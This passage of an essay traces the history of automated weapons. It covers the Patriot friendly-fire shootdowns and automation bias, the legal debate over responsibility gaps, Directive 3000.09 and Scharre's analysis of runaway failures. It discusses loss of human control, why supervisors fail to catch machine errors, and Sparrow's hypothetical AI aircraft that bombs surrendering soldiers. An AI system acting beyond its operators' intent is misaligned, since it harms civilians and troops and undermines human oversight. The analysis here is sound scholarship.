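After the Tornado shootdown, commanders wanted a second look before each launch. They put the launchers on standby and left the system in automatic mode, so that it could not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April 2003, Patriot displayed an incoming ballistic missile, and the officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready". Hawley believes the officer only wanted to prepare. The standby procedure had not made clear to the officer that readying a launcher was the last human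 step before firing. Because the system was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready, and the missile killed Lieutenant Nathan White in his Navy F/A-18.

Accounts differ on what the radar had detected. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reported the official conclusion that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile. Each report made the others seem more reliable. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference had created a missile track where there was nothing, and the interceptor found the jet while searching for its target. In both accounts, people acted on a false classification. Better recognition of aircraft would help with the first problem, but the second requires a way to spot tracks with no object behind them.

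### Supervising a machine that is nearly always right

US Patriot units fired on 11 targets in the war. Nine were ballistic missiles and two were friendly aircraft, an error rate of 18 per cent. The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the defence secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because no missile Patriot engaged caused damage or deaths among coalition forces.

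The board named three main weaknesses behind the friendly-fire incidents. First, the encrypted identification system worked very poorly, as exercises had already shown. Second, air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's procedures were largely automatic and its crews were trained to trust the software, an approach better suited to a heavy missile attack than to a sky full of friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30-day campaign, more than 4,000 for each ballistic missile that Patriot engaged.

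That ratio makes even a very accurate system hard to supervise. If Patriot had mistaken an aircraft for a missile on only one sortie in 4,000, it would have raised about ten false alarms during the campaign, roughly as many as there were real missiles. About half of its missile warnings would have been false, even though the computer would have classified more than 99.9 per cent of flights correctly. A crew told to trust each warning would have had no reason to expect so many false ones.

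In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who ran the Army's air-defence centre, asked how to keep operators alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley, who received the question, was not surprised by the shootings. In an unpublished 1992 paper, he had warned the Army about using Patriot in automatic mode. A technical specialist on the Army's investigation later told him that he had predicted everything that happened.

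Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, described two effects of automation bias. Operators stop monitoring the machine closely, so they miss its mistakes, and they accept its recommendations without weighing other evidence. Both habits are understandable when the machine is usually right, since checking takes effort and rarely finds an error. A long run of correct results also gives operators little practice at recognising a wrong one.

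Operators also lose skill when a computer classifies aircraft for them, because they get less practice at recognising what is normal. When something goes wrong, they have to work out what the computer has been doing before deciding whether to overrule it. In the Tornado case, the operators had about a minute to do both. Simulators help, but Hawley warned that it is hard to train people for the extreme situations in which they would need to intervene.

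Hawley blamed the Army more than its operators. Its designers had automated what they could and left the rest to people without establishing whether they could do it. Tests had shown that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but the crews' training did not cover this. Training relied on routine drills, and the Army put inexperienced soldiers in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry concluded that Patriot was "too lethal" for soldiers with so little training. According to Hawley, the board also wanted to reprimand the officer in the F/A-18 case for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was unfair because the crew had done what the Army taught them.

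### The gun at Lohatlha

In a third accident, on 12 October 2007, a twin-barrelled Oerlikon anti-aircraft gun swung out of its firing sector during a live-fire exercise at Lohatlha in South Africa and shot soldiers at neighbouring guns, killing nine and wounding more than a dozen. The gun could be aimed by computer, and the press soon asked whether software was to blame. An army spokesman said the gun had apparently jammed and then fired uncontrollably, and that the army assumed a mechanical problem. The official board of inquiry also blamed a mechanical failure, involving a broken pin in the gun, so the accident had little to do with an operator trusting a computer.

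Writers on autonomous weapons have often used Lohatlha as an early case of a robot killing people. According to the official finding, it was closer to an ordinary industrial accident, and in neither explanation did the computer identify the soldiers as targets. It still counts as a malfunction. The gun's two barrels can together fire about 18 rounds a second, so anyone nearby had almost no chance to stop it in time. Better maintenance, physical stops on the gun's movement and a safer layout of the firing line would address this failure, but training operators to question a computer would not.

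### From in the loop to on the loop

Some military planners expected human supervision to become harder still, and kept planning for more automation. In *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001), Thomas Adams, a retired US Army officer, argued that future weapons would be too fast, too small and too numerous for people to direct, and would produce more data than people could absorb. He expected humans to keep control of general policy but to lose control of individual actions before long. Wiener had made a similar point about speed in 1960, but Adams was describing weapons that armed forces were already developing.

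The US Air Force described a comparable change in its *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*. It expected humans to move increasingly from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for certain decisions. It also expected aircraft to make combat decisions within legal and policy limits without necessarily needing human input. Political and military leaders would first have to settle the legal and ethical questions about letting machines make lethal decisions.

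The plan described a future arrangement close to what Patriot crews had already tried. In automatic mode the crews were on the loop, and Hawley had concluded that people are very poor at that kind of supervision. Asking leaders to settle the legal questions did not deal with this problem, because a lawful policy can still give an operator a task that few people can do reliably.

### Did practice lower the standard?

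Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, two international relations scholars, argued in *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021) that air defence had changed what armed forces accept as adequate human control. They surveyed 28 air-defence systems and examined accidents including the Vincennes and both Patriot shootings. They held that an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets, know enough about the surrounding situation, and have the time and ability to question its output. In their view, decades of gradual automation had eroded all three, and armed forces' continued use of such systems had made it seem normal for a person to have little real influence over an attack.

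Patriot's history supports part of this argument. The Army first told crews not to use automatic mode, then came to rely on it after 1991. American policy required "positive human control" of such systems for roughly 20 years, but Hawley wrote that nobody had clearly defined the term. In his experience, developers and users considered the requirement met if there was a "warm body" at the controls. His account is strong evidence that people inside the institution had accepted a low standard, though it comes from one observer of one system.

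The response to the 2003 shootings, however, suggests that weak supervision had not become fully acceptable. After a Patriot unit shot down the F/A-18, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence, and it still held that authority in 2017. The Defense Science Board recommended more operator control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Vincennes fits Bode and Watts's argument less well than Patriot does, because the ship's crew made the decision themselves and ignored correct data.

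A simpler explanation is that the accidents came from faults in training and design, many of which the armed forces could fix. Technicians can load missing codes, programmers can narrow classification rules, and a display can warn that making a launcher ready will fire it. The US Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) reported satellite radios for battalion headquarters and software that classified aircraft better. Hawley credited the Army with increasing oversight of firing decisions and teaching trainees to question the computer's classifications.

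But by 2017 the Army had not substantially lengthened training, and soldiers still left their posts before becoming proficient. Similar errors recurred in tests of new software, especially when events did not follow the script. Hawley himself was no longer sure what training would be adequate for the job. A few design faults cannot easily explain these results. The Army seems to have known much of the remedy but not fully adopted it, and part of the problem may remain even with well-trained crews.

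Friendly fire has also continued outside the Army. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea (Fabey, *Investigation continues into friendly fire shoot-down of F/A-18 Super Hornet*). Both aviators ejected safely. One such accident is not enough to choose between the two explanations, because an untrained crew and an impossible task can lead to the same mistake.

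Bode and Watts have stronger evidence for what armed forces tolerated than for what they came to think was right. The Army kept a supervisory arrangement after its own experts had described its weaknesses, but it also tightened the rules when people died. Hawley did not want to abolish automatic mode either, because he thought a large salvo of ballistic missiles could overwhelm a crew that insisted on checking every target. He wanted soldiers to learn from experience when Patriot was reliable and when it needed closer scrutiny, which would require longer training and more years in the same job.

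## The legal dispute over responsibility, 2004–2016

After the Patriot shootings, people could at least argue about whether to blame an officer or the US Army's training and design. Meanwhile, philosophers and lawyers were asking whether a more independent weapon might leave nobody to blame. They used the term "responsibility gap" for cases where a machine does harm and no person can fairly be held responsible.

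### Machines that learn

In *The responsibility gap*, Matthias (2004) introduced the idea of such a gap for machines that learn. Matthias, who worked at the University of Kassel's computing centre in Germany, wrote about elevators, medical software and robot pets, and mentioned missiles only in passing.

He started from the principle that people should be held responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. With an ordinary machine, responsibility depends on the operating manual. An operator who follows the manual knows what the machine will do and is responsible for the result. If the machine behaves differently, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, unless the candle exploded. Occasionally nobody is responsible, as when a technician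 on Earth steers a Mars rover through a sandstorm, with radio signals taking 20 minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole.

Matthias then imagined a rover that learns. It records what each stretch of ground looks like and how hard it was to cross, and uses those records to choose its route. If this rover drives into a hole, the operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the method was sound and that the rover acted on experience it gained on Mars.

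In Matthias's account, the programmer's control shrinks by degrees. Someone who writes a program line by line can inspect it and correct any mistake. A neural network stores what it learns as the strengths of many connections, which nobody can read directly, so its makers have to infer what it has learned from tests. If the network keeps learning while in use, the test results go out of date. It also has to try actions that may fail, so some errors are part of how it works. Matthias described this as the designer losing control and handing it to the machine, which can happen without any malfunction.

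The argument explains well why a programmer may be unable to foresee a particular error, but it does not show that nobody is responsible for using the machine. Matthias allowed in a footnote that an elevator manufacturer might be at fault for selling a learning elevator without warning customers about the risks. A commander who sends a learning weapon into a town makes a similar choice. The argument also barely applies to a weapon whose software stays fixed. British investigators could trace the Tornado shooting to classification rules that people had written too broadly.

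Matthias thought that giving up learning machines was unrealistic and that society would have to find a new way to assign responsibility. Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University in Australia, came to a different conclusion about weapons.

### Sparrow's argument

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagined an aircraft controlled by artificial intelligence that recognizes that enemy soldiers have laid down their weapons and bombs them anyway, perhaps because guarding prisoners would be too great a burden. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge, so Sparrow asked whom a court should try for the aircraft's attack.

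Sparrow began from the premise that a war can be just only if someone can answer for the deaths in it. He thought this was partly a matter of respect, because killing people without anyone answering for it treats them like vermin, and their families are entitled to know who decided and why. He also had a practical reason, since nobody can enforce the rules of war without identifying who broke them. He accepted that some accidents are no one's fault, but he objected to weapons that typically leave nobody responsible, and he thought anti-personnel mines had the same defect.

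He then argued that a careless programmer deserves blame, but one who warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets has passed that risk on. If the machine learns, it may also make choices that its programmers could neither predict nor control, and blaming them for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.

The commanding officer is the more natural candidate for responsibility. An officer who orders artillery fire accepts that some shells will land in the wrong place and answers for them. Sparrow agreed that officers could fairly be held responsible in the same way for the weapons of 2007. But he argued that if a weapon really chose its own targets, its orders would influence its actions without determining them, and the officer would be blamed for a decision he or she had not made.

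The remaining candidate for responsibility was the machine itself. Sparrow argued that blame makes sense only where punishment does, and that punishment requires suffering. An army could dock a robot's wages or destroy it, but this would count as punishment only if people who later learned the robot was innocent would feel they had wronged it. Such a robot would be a person in the moral sense, so sending it to war would spare no one, because the army would have to care about its death as much as a soldier's.

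Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them fully but are too young to be blamed. He expected the weapons to stay in that position for the foreseeable future.

The argument depends mostly on the claim about the commander. Few people want to jail a careful programmer or put a robot on trial, and if the officer who launches the weapon can fairly answer for what it does, there is no responsibility gap. This claim is also the least clear part of the argument. Unpredictability alone cannot excuse the officer, because artillery is unpredictable too. Sparrow needed the machine to choose in some stronger sense, which he admitted had to remain "somewhat mysterious". He also said that no existing weapon came close to it.

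The child-soldier comparison can also suggest a way to assign responsibility. In 2012 the International Criminal Court convicted the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga of conscripting children and using them in combat. The court did not have to decide who was to blame for each of the children's acts, because using them was itself the crime. If states banned a type of autonomous weapon in the same way, anyone who deployed it would be responsible from the start.

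In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens agreed with Sparrow that someone must be responsible, but proposed that a person of high enough standing could accept responsibility in advance for whatever the weapon did. Consent removes some of the unfairness that troubled Sparrow. The proposal would work better for resignations and public blame than for prison, since criminal courts convict people for what they did and intended, whatever responsibility they volunteered to accept.

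Sparrow thought that requiring human approval for each attack would avoid the problem for a while. The manager of the US Army's Future Combat Systems, a programme to build unmanned vehicles and weapons, assured him that people would make the final decision, but Sparrow expected faster combat and jammed radio links to take that decision away from them. He also asked whether a pilot is responsible for shooting at an icon that software has wrongly marked as hostile. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado four years earlier had been in nearly that position.

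### Would machines behave better than soldiers?

Ronald Arkin, an American roboticist, thought machines should be compared with how soldiers actually behave. In his 2009 book *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots*, he argued that machines might eventually obey the laws of war better than people do. A robot does not have to protect its own life, so it can hold its fire while a target is uncertain. *War Torts* (Crootof, 2016) cited Arkin for the point that machines would also be free of anger, fatigue, racism and "scenario fulfillment", the distortion that Navy doctors suspected aboard the Vincennes.

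The Vincennes incident is good evidence for Arkin's argument, because the ship's computer had the airliner's altitude right and a frightened crew got it wrong. The Patriot incidents are evidence against it, because the computer made the mistake. Neither case is much evidence about the robots he had in mind, which would have to recognise civilians as well as aircraft.

Noel Sharkey, a professor of artificial intelligence and robotics at the University of Sheffield, thought much less of the technology. In *Robots at war*, he objected to giving life-and-death decisions to machines "not bright enough to be called stupid". Lack of fear does not make a machine safer if it cannot understand what it is looking at. Sharkey expected armies to introduce autonomous weapons gradually, with little warning, and wanted international law to settle first where and when they could be used.

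Better software could in principle settle the disagreement between Arkin and Sharkey, but not the one between Arkin and Sparrow. If robots killed half as many civilians as soldiers did, Arkin's hope would be fulfilled, but Sparrow would still want to know who was responsible for the remaining deaths.

### Human Rights Watch and the call for a ban

In November 2012 Human Rights Watch, an international campaigning organisation, published *Losing Humanity* and called on governments to ban fully autonomous weapons. Two military lawyers at the US Naval War College, Schmitt and Thurnher, soon wrote a long reply, *Out of the Loop* (2013). *Out of the Loop* quoted Human Rights Watch as concluding that such weapons would be unable to follow the rules on distinction and proportionality, and that there was no "fair and effective way" to assign legal responsibility for what the weapons did.

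Human Rights Watch's *Making the Case* (2016), written with Harvard Law School's human rights clinic, set out 16 objections to a ban and answered each. On distinction, it argued that telling a fighter from a civilian often means judging a person's intentions from their tone of voice or movements. Schmitt and Thurnher had pointed to sensors that measure an object's shape, speed and material, intercept its communications and watch it for hours. Such sensors would help a weapon find a tank but are less obviously useful for deciding whether a man walking out of a building wants to surrender.

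Lawyers test proportionality by asking whether a reasonable military commander would have launched the attack. Human Rights Watch quoted one opponent of a ban who thought software could estimate the harm to civilians but probably could not, in the near future, make a robust estimate of the military advantage. Human Rights Watch also argued that someone has to make this judgment when the weapon strikes. A commander who launches a weapon hours earlier can only rely on the manufacturer's prediction of what it will do.

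Human Rights Watch's case on accountability relied more on law than Sparrow's did. *Mind the Gap* (2015) concluded that neither criminal nor civil law could guarantee that anyone would be held responsible for harm caused by an autonomous weapon. A commander who used the weapon to murder civilians would be guilty, but not one who could not have foreseen the attack. Victims would also have trouble suing, because governments are generally immune from lawsuits over how they fight, and American law protects a contractor that built the weapon to the government's specifications.

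The objection based on human dignity would still apply if a general took full responsibility for every strike. Human Rights Watch said that fully autonomous weapons would cross a moral threshold because a machine cannot understand the value of a life or what it means to end one. This objection frames loss of control as delegated judgment. People who do not share the intuition behind it have little reason to be persuaded.

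Christof Heyns, the UN's special rapporteur on unlawful killings, raised the issue of autonomous weapons at the Human Rights Council in 2013. He asked states to suspend the testing, production and use of these weapons until they had agreed on rules, a more cautious request than a permanent ban. Human Rights Watch cited his view that proportionality requires "distinctively human judgement". He was less sure than the campaigners that the responsibility gap was permanent. According to Crootof, Heyns suggested that states might amend the rules on command responsibility and put more emphasis on state responsibility. He added that commanders could fairly face criminal liability only if they understood the programming well enough.

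### Unlawful weapons and unlawful uses

Schmitt and Thurnher thought Human Rights Watch had confused whether a weapon is unlawful in itself with whether someone uses it unlawfully. A biological weapon is unlawful even if an army uses it only against enemy soldiers, while a rifle is a lawful weapon that someone can use unlawfully, such as by shooting a prisoner. The lawyers accepted that some autonomous weapons might be unlawful in themselves, but they saw no reason to classify all of them that way.

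Schmitt and Thurnher argued that armed forces could lawfully use even a weapon that could not recognise civilians at all, for example against tanks in a remote desert or from warships on the high seas far from shipping routes. They compared this to the inaccurate Scud missiles that Iraq fired in 1991. Firing Scuds at cities was unlawful because the missiles could not reliably hit any particular military target there, but firing them at troops in open desert could be lawful.

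Human Rights Watch answered with the history of cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. Defenders of those munitions had also described attacks on lone targets in empty deserts, but armies then used them in populated areas of Iraq in 2003 and Lebanon in 2006. This history is a fair basis for predicting how armies will behave and a good reason to want a treaty, but it does not show that autonomous weapons are already unlawful, which was the claim the two lawyers disputed.

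Schmitt and Thurnher held that responsibility lies with the people who act before the weapon does, by programming it or deciding to launch it. In their view, an operator who sends a weapon that cannot recognise civilians into a place where civilians and fighters mix commits the war crime of indiscriminate attack. A superior who ordered the attack, or knew about it and did nothing, is also guilty. They thought designers should answer for war crimes only if they had built the weapon to commit them.

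Schmitt and Thurnher did not regard autonomy by itself as a loss of control, because the people in charge still choose the type of target, the area and the time, and decide whether to use the weapon at all. Someone who fires a self-guided missile also has no control over it after launch, but has still controlled the attack. Control is lost when the weapon operates outside those limits. Schmitt and Thurnher thought this could happen through an ordinary malfunction, as with any weapon, or because an enemy hacked it. They dismissed the idea of a robot developing a life of its own as a Hollywood invention.

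That last judgment fits poorly with their prediction, a few pages earlier, that autonomous weapons would learn from their surroundings and use general artificial intelligence to solve complex problems. Limits on area and target type are reassuring for a weapon that compares radar signals with a list, but less so for one whose behaviour changes after the officer has launched it, the case Matthias had worried about.

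The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman went further in a 2013 essay for the Hoover Institution, an American research centre. They doubted that a ban would work, and argued that it would be wrong to give up weapons that reduced the harm of war to preserve the principle that an individual must always be accountable. They preferred to put more weight on the responsibility of states. Human Rights Watch replied that accountability also deters future crimes and gives victims redress. This reply is strongest against weapons whose benefits are still hypothetical. If a weapon had a proven record of saving civilians, campaigners would have to explain why preserving individual accountability justified more civilian deaths.

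### A case where nobody was reckless

Rebecca Crootof, then at Yale Law School, focused on accidents rather than crimes. One of her examples was a torpedo-armed vessel that patrols a set area, attacks whatever it identifies as an enemy warship, and sinks a cruise ship.

Suppose the navy tested the vessel thoroughly and its commander sent it only into waters closed to civilian traffic. A storm disabled a cruise ship and carried it into the area. The ship's damaged propeller sounded like an enemy destroyer, and the vessel attacked it, killing everyone aboard. Nobody intended this or had any particular reason to expect it.

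A war crime normally requires intention or recklessness, and recklessness means knowingly accepting the risk of a result. Crootof argued that a commander is not reckless merely for knowing that any complex weapon might fail in some way, since commanders also know that any soldier might commit a crime.

Prosecutors could try command responsibility, under which superiors are held responsible for failing to prevent or punish the crimes of people they control. But that doctrine requires a subordinate who has committed a crime, and a machine without intentions cannot commit one. The commander must also have had some warning. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia required information alarming enough to justify further inquiry, and the commander in this example had none.

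Some lawyers proposed making it a crime to deploy an autonomous weapon negligently. Crootof thought this would be a mistake, because fatal carelessness is so common in war that nearly every commander would become a criminal. Such a law would also not help in the cruise ship case, since the commander was careful. A requirement of meaningful human control would not help either, because a well-informed operator can make a reasonable decision that ends in disaster.

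Schmitt and Thurnher's reasoning leads to the same verdict, though it would trouble them less. They had shown that there is someone whose conduct can be examined, and here the examination clears that person. Sparrow could tolerate the sinking as a single accident, but not a weapon that regularly caused such accidents.

Crootof proposed that states recognise "war torts", which she defined as serious violations of international humanitarian law for which a state is responsible. In domestic law, a tort is a wrong for which someone can owe compensation without having committed a crime, so her proposal did not depend on finding a criminal. For autonomous weapons, liability would be strict. The state would have to pay however careful it had been, and the relatives would not need to find an error in the code.

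Strict liability also gives a navy a reason to use the weapon less often, because the navy must pay for every accident. If it paid only when it was careless, it could take every precaution, send out a hundred vessels and leave the victims to bear the cost of the remaining accidents. Crootof would also make the state pay for accidents caused by hackers, which gives the navy a reason to protect the vessels from them.

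Crootof used Iran Air 655 to show that states will sometimes pay compensation even when they refuse to accept blame. In 1996 the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families, without admitting fault. Crootof described the shooting as a case in which Aegis mislabelled the airliner, but the Navy's investigators found that the crew had mislabelled it. The settlement is therefore evidence about how governments behave after a disaster, not about autonomous weapons. No one was publicly punished for the shooting, which shows that a disaster can leave nobody to punish even when people make all the decisions.

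Getting states to accept such a system would be hard. Only 72 of the UN's 193 members had accepted the general jurisdiction of the International Court of Justice, so Crootof suggested a special tribunal where independent representatives could sue on behalf of victims. She acknowledged that governments had negotiated more than a dozen treaties on liability for environmental damage and brought few of them into force. But she argued that after a massacre by a machine the public would demand that somebody pay, and that states would prefer paying compensation to facing a trial. This is plausible for a government that expects to lose such a trial, but a powerful state may expect to avoid both.

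Human Rights Watch objected that money is no substitute for a finding that someone did wrong, but in the cruise ship case no individual did, so a conviction would be unjust. A more serious problem is that Crootof's definition required a war tort to violate the law, and an attack that kills civilians through an honest and reasonable mistake may be lawful. The navy's lawyers could argue that the sinking was such an attack, and the relatives might get nothing.

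### What each side conceded

Crootof addressed that problem in a later article also titled *War Torts* (2022). She wrote that the law of armed conflict has a built-in accountability gap, because nobody owes anything to civilians whom a lawful attack harms by accident. She thus gave up much of the claim that autonomous weapons had created the gap, but she also broadened the case for compensation, since a family bombed by a human pilot has the same complaint.

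Sparrow also changed his position in *Robots and respect* (2016), accepting that there was an ethical case for letting machines choose targets in some settings. He still had a moral objection, but now based it on whether the weapon expressed respect for the people it was aimed at. In a response in the same journal, also titled *Robots and Respect* (2016), his critics called the difference between autonomous and accepted weapons illusory, because a landmine or a high-altitude bomb does not express much respect for anyone.

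Human Rights Watch softened its wording but kept the same demand. By 2016 it said that autonomous weapons would "likely be unable to comply reliably" with the law, and it conceded that almost any condemned weapon would be lawful in some conceivable situation. Its argument now depended more on how armies would use the weapons once they owned them.

On the other side, Arkin, Schmitt and Thurnher made concessions that fell short of a ban. In 2013, Arkin supported a moratorium on deployment until the technology could meet international standards. Schmitt and Thurnher had called the question of whom to hold responsible "very reasonable" and accepted that existing law would severely limit the use of some autonomous weapons.

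Lawyers continued to argue over the gap. A later book chapter, *Accountability*, rejects the claim that autonomy would create one. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) instead traces the gap to chains of human and machine errors that are hard to separate afterwards. The Patriot shootings fit that description better than they fit Sparrow's example of a robot acting for its own reasons. Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, urged courts to treat military AI as a "digital subordinate" of the commander. To do so, courts would have to drop or stretch the requirement that the subordinate commit a crime.

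According to the ICRC's *Three lessons on the regulation of autonomous weapons systems* (2023), diplomats in the UN expert group agreed that the existing rules on state responsibility and war crimes applied to autonomous weapons, but discussed only superficially how those rules would work. They spent more time on how people should exercise responsibility before an attack.

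## The Pentagon's 2012 directive and weapon failures

While lawyers argued over who should be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's mistakes, the Pentagon was working to prevent them. It treated loss of control as a set of failures that engineers could make less common and that senior officials could check for before troops received the weapon. Some of its advisers also wanted more autonomy and worried that fear of it was holding the armed forces back.

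### A case for more autonomy

According to the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012), the armed forces were making too little use of autonomy. The board blamed poor design, weak coordination between the services, and the rush to send drones to war without enough training. It also blamed the word "autonomy", which made reporters and some military leaders imagine computers "taking uncontrolled action".

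The board replied that humans supervise every autonomous system "at some level", and that the software contains the limits its designers chose. This is only partly reassuring, because a crew that launches a Harpy supervises it at some level but may not know which radar it will hit, and the designers' limits help only in situations they thought of.

The board called many systems brittle, meaning they worked well in the situations their designers had planned for and badly in others. It linked some friendly-fire deaths to new kinds of failure introduced by autonomy, citing Hawley's work on Patriot. It also found that no unmanned autonomous system had completed formal operational testing before troops received it, because commanders needed the systems urgently. Troops often learned to use them in combat.

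Existing test methods did not suit these machines either. Engineers usually script a vehicle's path in advance and often abort the test if the vehicle strays, which in many cases damages or destroys it. That is sensible for a missile, but an autonomous vehicle is supposed to choose its own path. The board wanted tests of whether the machine's choices served the mission, and computer models that predicted its behaviour and showed how uncertain the prediction was.

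The board also asked for training that would "explicitly build trust" in autonomous systems. The Patriot crews had trusted their system too much, so it was not obvious that operators needed more trust. The board's proposal for screens that show operators the basis for a machine's decisions was more promising, because it would help them judge when to trust the machine.

Finally, the board told the Pentagon to stop ranking machines by "levels of autonomy". A drone might fly itself home while a person decides whether it fires, so a single level is a poor description of who controls what. The board wanted designers to decide, for each stage of a mission, which tasks to give the computer and which to leave to people. It considered it essential that a person decide when the Air Force's drones release weapons.

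### What the directive covers

On 21 November 2012, two days after Human Rights Watch called for a ban, the deputy defence secretary signed the Department of Defense's policy on autonomous weapons, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), better known as Directive 3000.09. Paul Scharre, then a Pentagon official, led the working group that drafted it, according to *Paul Scharre*, a New York Times speaker biography. Apart from administrative edits in 2017, the text stayed the same until the Pentagon reissued it in 2023. It is now due for another revision, ordered in 2026.

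The directive defines an autonomous weapon system by who selects the target, so the term includes weapons that a human supervises and can override. A semi-autonomous weapon is meant to engage only the targets, or "specific target groups", that a human operator has selected. Its software may still find possible targets, identify them, rank those the operator has selected and time the shot.

Whether some weapons count as semi-autonomous or autonomous depends partly on how soldiers use them. A homing missile that finds its target after launch counts as semi-autonomous if the crew follows procedures that make it likely that only the intended target will be in the missile's view. If the crew fired the same missile into an area where they merely hoped to find a target, it would be similar to a Harpy with a shorter flight time.

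The directive requires designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that the people using them keep "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not define "appropriate" or require a human to approve each attack. It is more specific about the controls, requiring that trained operators can readily understand them, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures for switching functions on and off. These requirements are sensible responses to the air-defence accidents, though the directive does not set a minimum time for an operator to think.

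Mines fall outside the policy altogether, as do cyber weapons and unarmed drones.

### Failures and "loss of control"

The Pentagon defined a failure broadly, as any real or perceived loss of function, or any inability of the system to perform as intended or designed. The causes it listed included human error, problems in how people and machines interact, malfunctions, poor communications and coding errors. The list also included "unanticipated situations on the battlefield" and enemy actions such as cyber attacks, supply chain tampering, jamming, false signals and decoys.

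The 2012 directive focuses mainly on failures that lead to an "unintended engagement", meaning the use of force that damages people or objects the operators did not intend to target. The term also covers harm to bystanders beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow. If a loitering munition mistook a bus for a rocket launcher and struck it, that would be an unintended engagement. If it correctly identified a launcher towed by the bus, and the passengers' deaths were within the permitted limits, the strike would not count as one. An opponent of delegating judgment to machines would object to both strikes.

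The directive uses "loss of control" more narrowly than most public debate does. Its policy section refers to "loss of control of the system to unauthorized parties", meaning seizure, and lists this as a separate danger alongside failures that could lead to unintended engagements. The remedies for seizure include protection against tampering and secure information systems, while testing is meant to reduce both dangers.

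Later parts of the directive mostly shorten the phrase to "loss of control of the system", which on its own could cover a weapon that simply stops obeying its operators. The short version is more likely an abbreviation, because the section on testing refers back to the paragraph containing the full phrase. The directive therefore does not treat a machine that resists its operators as a danger in its own right. Its broad definition of failure could still cover such behaviour, and testers must look for "unanticipated emergent behavior", meaning unplanned behaviour that arises from complex interactions.

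The directive also requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a time consistent with what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must stop or seek further human input before continuing. This rule would prevent a munition from circling for hours after the battle has moved on. But it limits only time, so it would not stop a weapon that attacked a bus in its first minute because its software had wrongly identified the bus as a target with high confidence. A rule that made the weapon stop when it was unsure of its target would not prevent that attack either.

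The directive also bars a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned vehicle from selecting new targets if it loses contact with its operators. Otherwise, jamming could cause the weapon to attack targets that no human had approved.

### Senior review

Most weapons the directive covers go through the Pentagon's normal approval process. An autonomous weapon outside the exempt categories needs approval from three senior officials: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for acquisition, technology and logistics, and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it before formal development, when they check the design and testing plans, and again before troops receive it, when they check test results, training and doctrine. Both reviews include a legal assessment.

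The directive exempts three broad categories of weapons from senior review. The first is semi-autonomous weapons. The second is supervised autonomous weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against sudden or overwhelming attacks, as long as they do not select humans as targets. The third is autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as electronic jamming, against equipment. If there is an urgent military need, the deputy defence secretary can also waive every review requirement except the legal assessment.

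The automatic modes of Patriot and Aegis therefore did not need senior review, even though Patriot was the best-documented case of an automatic mode going wrong. The exemption makes some sense, since those systems have known limits and face missiles too fast for people to handle one by one. They still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing and controls. But the exemption meant senior officials would mainly review weapons that did not yet exist.

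The directive did not ban any type of weapon. A later Defense Science Board study, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DoD releases autonomy study* (2016), considered the lack of a ban and the "much more rigorous review" to be the points most relevant to public concerns.

### Fifty weapons with the same fault

After leaving the Pentagon for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Scharre examined what could go wrong with weapons that normally worked. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) sets aside law and ethics and assumes that an army could use the weapon lawfully in at least some situations. Scharre used "loss of control" more broadly than the directive he had helped to write, applying it whenever a system stops behaving as its operators intended, whatever the cause. In his view, operators keep control only if they can predict where the system will fail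 and correct it when it does.

Scharre's main concern was how much damage a weapon could do before anyone corrected it. This depends on its explosive power, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can travel and how long operators take to respond. He compared weapons that could all use the same sensor to find enemy radars. The American HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a known or likely radar, so a faulty sensor has little time or space to find a wrong target. A Harpy can search for more than two and a half hours, but it can strike only once. A reusable autonomous drone with several missiles could keep making the same mistake until it had fired them all.

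Identical weapons make the problem worse because they run the same software. Suppose an army has 50 identical drones in the air, and a fault makes them all start identifying friendly trucks as enemy vehicles. If each drone fires once a minute and the operators need three minutes to notice the problem and stop them, the drones could make up to 50 × 3 = 150 wrong attacks. If the operators needed six minutes, there could be 300. If each drone carried only one missile, there could be no more than 50.

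Now suppose each drone must wait for approval before every shot. If one officer handles all the requests and sees the result of each attack before approving the next, the officer can stop after one mistake. If 50 operators each approve a first shot at the same moment, there could be 50 wrong attacks, but the operators can refuse the second round. This helps only if they are willing and able to refuse. If all 50 approve whatever appears on their screens, once a minute for three minutes, they would also allow 150 wrong attacks.

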